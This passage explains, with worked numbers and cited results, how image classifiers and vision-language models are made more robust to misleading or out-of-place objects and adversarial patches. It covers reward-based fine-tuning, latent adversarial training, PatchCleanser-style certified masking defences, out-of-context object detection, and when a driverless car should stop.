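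For each question, the model writes eight answers with its reasoning. An answer earns one point for being right and one for following the required format. The training method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Suppose all eight answers follow the format, and six are right. The right ones earn 2 points each and the wrong ones 1, so the average is 1.75. The right answers get an advantage of about 0.6 and the wrong ones about −1.7, so training makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the model learns most from questions it gets right only some of the time.

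| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on ORIC-Bench | 79.55 | 82.79 |
| Unexpected objects found when present | 74.55% | 75.92% |
| Expected objects rejected when absent | 84.68% | 89.83% |
| F1 on AMBER (objects, their properties and relations) | 87.48 | 90.49 |
| F1 on HallusionBench (illusions and figures) | 69.37 | 69.81 |

Most of the overall gain came from questions about absent objects. After training, the model answered about 51 more of those 1,000 questions correctly, compared with about 14 more of the 1,000 about objects that were present. The training mainly taught it not to report a ball on an empty baseball field. It did little to help the model notice a train in an office, which is the case that involves a new combination. Perhaps rewards can change how a model weighs what it sees more easily than they can make it extract more from a small or blurry object.

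The improvement on AMBER suggests that the model learned more than the style of ORIC's questions. It doesn't show whether the model can handle pairs of objects that were absent from training, because the training and test questions draw on the same 80 kinds of object and were split only by photograph, so the same pair could appear in both.

### Changing what the network relies on

If a network errs because it gives a cue too much weight, one can try to change that weight. The way that takes the least computation is to leave the layers that compute features unchanged and retrain only the last layer, on pictures in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the label.

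In the earlier invented example of the whale, each unit of the stitching-and-teeth feature added 2 to the logit for "great white shark" and 4 to the logit for "baseball". Suppose that retraining on whales with balls lowers the first weight to 0.5. A small ball that raises the feature by 0.98 now raises the shark logit from 5 to only about 5.5, so the network still answers "grey whale", whose logit is 6. A large ball still makes it answer "baseball", as it should.

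This change also lowers the shark score for real sharks. If an open-mouthed shark raises the feature by 2, the feature now adds 1 point to the score instead of 4. The earlier layers still respond to teeth and stitching with the same feature, so unless another feature separates the two objects, the last layer can reduce false shark labels only by missing more real sharks.

A more drastic version is to remove a feature's contribution altogether. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they blocked 15 attention heads in CLIP, which reduced its errors on misleading labels. Someone has to identify the harmful component before making such a repair, so these repairs don't extend to combinations nobody has thought of. They can also remove something useful, since a model that ignores writing does better on an apple labelled "iPod" but worse on a road sign.

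*Latent adversarial training* avoids the need to name the cue. It disturbs the network's internal activations instead of the picture. If h is the activation vector for a training picture with the label y, and g is the rest of the network, training minimises

the largest value of L(g(h + d), y) over all disturbances d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

This applies the same formula as for pixel perturbations, but inside the network. It could help because a baseball in an image changes thousands of pixel values but may shift only a few features. A disturbance to those features can imitate the shift, so nobody has to think of the baseball in advance.

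ε is hard to choose. If it is too small, the training won't cover the baseball. If it is large enough to cover everything a second object might do, some disturbances will turn the activations for a whale into those for a real shark or a large baseball, and the training will still teach the network to answer "grey whale". Lp adversarial training has the same problem with pixels, but a small limit on pixel changes keeps the true label fixed. Nobody can look at a disturbance inside the network and tell what it depicts.

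*Object-centred* networks are designed to keep evidence from different objects separate. They divide the features of a picture among a small number of groups, ideally one for each object, and classify each group separately. In the invented example, the whale's group would have 6 for "grey whale" and 5 for "great white shark", and the small ball's group would have 3.9 for "baseball" and 2 for "great white shark". The network would name both objects correctly, even though the stitching feature would still count towards "great white shark".

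This design fits the requirement to leave true answers about the added object alone, and it needs no list of combinations, but it depends on dividing the picture correctly. In the drawing experiment by Wiedemer and colleagues, even a network with the right structure built in did much worse when one shape always hid parts of the other. Detectors already classify objects in separate boxes, but the elephant still affected them because features inside a box can depend on pixels outside it. Separate groups also wouldn't help a model that misses a train because it has learned that trains are unlikely in offices, if that association affects how it interprets the train's own group.

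### Masking the picture and comparing the answers

All the defences so far might fail against a determined attacker. One family of methods gives a proof instead. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, cover parts of the picture and check whether the classifier's answer changes. Their method works with any image classifier:

1. Choose the largest patch to defend against, and lay out a grid of overlapping square masks so that a patch of that size always fits completely under at least one of them. For a patch 32 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, a grid of six by six masks works if each is 64 pixels wide.
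2. Classify the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority answer, keep it in place and add a second mask at each of the 36 positions. If the answer never changes, return it.
4. If no minority answer passes this test, return the most common answer from step 2.

To see why this can work, suppose a classifier labels a whale photograph "grey whale" under every pair of masks, and someone then adds a baseball that fits under one mask. At least one mask hides the ball completely, and with that mask the classifier still answers "grey whale", so the 36 answers can't all be "great white shark".

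The classifier might answer "great white shark" when a mask leaves part of the ball visible. If that is a minority answer, it fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the ball and changes the answer back to "grey whale". The answer from the first-round mask that hid the ball passes, because the classifier is then given only a whale photograph with two masks on it. The defence therefore returns "grey whale", either as the surviving minority answer or as the most common one.

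The argument does not depend on what the patch looks like, so it covers an optimised sticker, a photograph of a baseball or an object that nobody has thought of. It also holds if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. Xiang and colleagues can therefore certify a test photograph by trying all pairs of masks on the original, without running any attack.

The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that they certified with a vision transformer.

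| Largest square patch | Share of the picture | Photographs certified |
|---|---|---|
| 22 pixels wide | 1% | 66.4% |
| 32 pixels wide | 2% | 62.1% |
| 39 pixels wide | 3% | 59.0% |
| 64 pixels wide | 8% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels wide | 25% | 20.5% |

These figures are lower bounds, since the model may still classify a photograph correctly without a certificate. The defence slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 84.8% for the transformer alone to 83.9% with the 2% setting.

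Masking slows down classification. Classifying one picture with 36 masks took 0.67 seconds, during which a car at 40 mph travels about 12 metres. A smaller set of larger masks cut this to 0.08 seconds, but only 44.3% of photographs could be certified. Faster hardware and running the masks in parallel would both make it faster.

### Signs that depend on one small symbol

PatchCleanser's proof works only if the classifier still recognises the object when masks hide parts of it. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that this condition is rarely met for traffic signs. With a normally trained ResNet-50 and a patch covering 2.4% of the picture, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of the signs.

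A single mask can hide the digits of a speed limit. In a smaller network, masks at the border caused errors on about 3% of signs, while the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs could be certified.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. For ResNet-50, this raised the certified share from 4.8% to 60.0% and accuracy against actual adversarial patches from 74.6% to 85.7%. Before this training, the defended network was slightly less accurate against these patches than the undefended one (76.6%). The patches were designed to fool the undefended network, so an attacker who knew the defence might do better, but could not fool the defended network on a certified image.

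A network that can name a speed limit when most of the digits are hidden may be using the visible fragments, or it may be relying on something else that goes with that limit in the data, such as the surroundings. In the second case, the defence would have introduced a new spurious correlation.

### Where the guarantee stops

The certificate covers one patch up to a chosen size, and many recombinations are larger than that. The natural images in SNAFUE's attacks covered about 15% of the picture, which falls between the last two rows of the table. An elephant in the foreground of a living room may cover far more.

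The shape and number of patches matter too. Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% of 500 sampled photographs against any square patch covering 1% of the picture, but only 49.8% against any rectangle of that area and 45.8% against two such squares. With two patches, the classifier has to be right under every combination of up to four masks. For a grid of 36 masks, this raises the number of combinations from 666 for one patch to 66,711. Goh and colleagues wrote a word eight times across a photograph, and a defence against that would need up to 16 masks at once.

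Some changes have no clear edges that a mask could follow. The blue water that makes a model label a swimming hole a "grotto" can't be masked without masking the swimming hole too. The office that makes a model overlook a train fills all of the picture except the train.

Later work has mostly kept the same kind of limit. *CertMask* (2025) measures certified accuracy on ImageNet against single squares covering 1% to 3% of the picture.

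The certificate starts from a clean photograph with a known label, but in use, a picture from the camera may already contain the baseball, and the system has to determine whether its own answer is reliable. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the earlier masking methods can never certify such a picture if the object has fooled the underlying classifier, because the mask that hides the object changes the answer, and certification requires the answer to stay the same under every mask.

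Their own method gets around this by using up to four masks and treating clean and patched pictures differently. It reaches 35.1% on ImageNet by a measure that covers already patched pictures, but for a patch only 16 pixels wide, or about 0.5% of the picture. It also assumes that the input has at most one patch, which suits a sticker on a sign better than a crowded street, where any object could mislead the classifier.

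The most serious conflict is with the requirement to preserve correct answers, because a guarantee that no small object can change the answer applies to pedestrians as well as stickers. This is harmless when the task is to name the whale. It is more of a problem for *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the same masking procedure to classifiers that give several labels per picture. If the procedure certifies that a photograph will not receive the label "baseball" whatever small object someone adds, adding a real baseball can't produce that label either. A driving system needs to change its answer when a child runs into the road.

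### Flagging objects that don't fit the scene

Another defence leaves the model unchanged and adds a check that warns when something looks out of place. Ordinary anomaly checks are poorly suited to this. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that recent detectors built on models such as CLIP look for defects in an object's appearance and don't model whether a normal-looking object suits its surroundings.

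Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, compare two predictions for each object. One network names the object from its own pixels. Another predicts the name with the help of the other objects in the picture, including their classes, sizes and positions. If the two predictions disagree strongly, the system flags the object. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

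D = sum over classes of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the probability of a class in one prediction and q is its probability in the other. If the pixels give 90% for "elephant" and 10% for "chair", while the context gives 1% and 99%, D is about 3.8. If the object is a real chair, the pixels give 90% for "chair" and the context prediction is unchanged, so D is about 0.14.

The researchers tested this on about 106,000 COCO photographs into which they had pasted an object that was out of place or far too big. They report the AUC, which is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen out-of-place object higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one (0.5 if it guesses at random).

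| What the system was given | AUC, pasted photographs | AUC, simulated apartments |
|---|---|---|
| True boxes and true names | 0.980 | 0.709 |
| True boxes only | 0.897 | 0.587 |
| Nothing but the picture | 0.771 | Not reported |

The drop in values down the second column shows a circular problem. To flag an elephant as out of place, the system first has to find it and recognise it as an elephant, but it is supposed to catch cases where detectors miss the elephant or label it a chair.

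A baseline test also gives reason to doubt the best figure. The researchers flagged objects for which the classifier had low confidence, and this got an AUC of 0.043. Reversing the rule, to flag the objects with the highest confidence, would have scored 0.957, so confidence was highly informative here, although the researchers conclude that it is unreliable. The pasted objects were apparently easier to recognise than the rest, perhaps because they were large and nothing covered them. Some of the system's success may therefore come from traces of the pasting. In the simulated apartments, the reversed baseline would get 0.598, slightly better than the system did without the true names.

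Better training material now exists. Yang and colleagues made 97,722 pictures by replacing objects in COCO photographs with generated ones, and used a large vision-language model to label each new object as in or out of context. Generating the objects avoids the cut edges that pasting leaves, but the labels come from a type of model that itself has trouble with odd scenes.

### What to do with a warning

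Even a good detector of odd scenes would mostly flag scenes that the model handles correctly. Suppose a model sees 10,000 scenes, of which 500 are odd, and errs on 50 of the odd ones and none of the others. A detector that flags 90% of odd scenes and 5% of ordinary ones will raise 450 + 475 = 925 warnings. About 45 of these will be for scenes the model got wrong. The other 880 are unnecessary, and how much harm they do depends on how the system responds to a warning.

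One defence is to let the classifier abstain, usually when its highest probability falls below a threshold. However, many of the errors here come with high confidence. The classifier gave "fly" a probability of 97% for the bee with a traffic light, so a threshold of 95% would not have caught that error.

Comparing masked versions of the picture is more reliable for small objects. Xiang and colleagues also tested Minority Reports, an older masking defence that only has to raise an alarm when it detects a possible patch. It reached a certified rate of up to 74.3% for a patch covering 2% of the picture, because detecting an attack is easier than recovering the right answer. However, an attacker can make such a system raise the alarm every time, which is enough for someone who wants to stop a driverless taxi, as the protesters with traffic cones did.

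Whether to stop is a matter of comparing costs. Stopping is worthwhile if

chance of a harmful error × cost of the error > cost of stopping

If hitting someone is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, a car should stop whenever the chance of hitting someone is above 1 in 10,000. By the same rule, a photo library should guess, because a wrong label there does almost no harm. But the harm from stopping a car varies from small in an empty car park to large on a motorway or in front of an ambulance. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was one attempt to balance the harm from unnecessary stops against the risk of hitting someone.

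A second sensor can reduce the number of doubtful cases. Lidar measures shape and distance, so there is no obvious way for a misleading word on a sign to fool it. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1 in 100 obstacles and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle 1 in 10,000 times. But their errors are least likely to be independent in unusual scenes. If the lidar misses 30% of the obstacles that the camera misses, both miss about 1 in 330.

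In the Tempe crash, the software detected the woman but misclassified her and wrongly predicted her path, so another sensor wouldn't necessarily have prevented the crash. A simpler rule of braking for anything solid moving towards the car's path, whatever its label, might have prevented it. This rule needs no list of combinations and no change to object recognition, but it requires reliable tracking. It would also make the car brake for a drifting plastic bag if the sensors registered the bag as solid.

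People are the best available check on recognition, and in Gairola and colleagues' test, unusual combinations of objects hardly affected them. But they had time to look, and there is no time for that when a car is about to hit something. Human review suits slower decisions, such as whether to send police to a school, though the gun-detection incident in Baltimore County still went wrong after reviewers had cancelled the alert.

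The amount of review also has to be manageable. If each warning takes a person 30 seconds, the 925 warnings in the example need almost eight hours of work to catch 45 errors. That may be worthwhile for a hospital or a school, but a fleet of cars that met 10,000 scenes every few minutes would need a large staff. People who see 20 harmless warnings for every real one may also start to approve them without looking.
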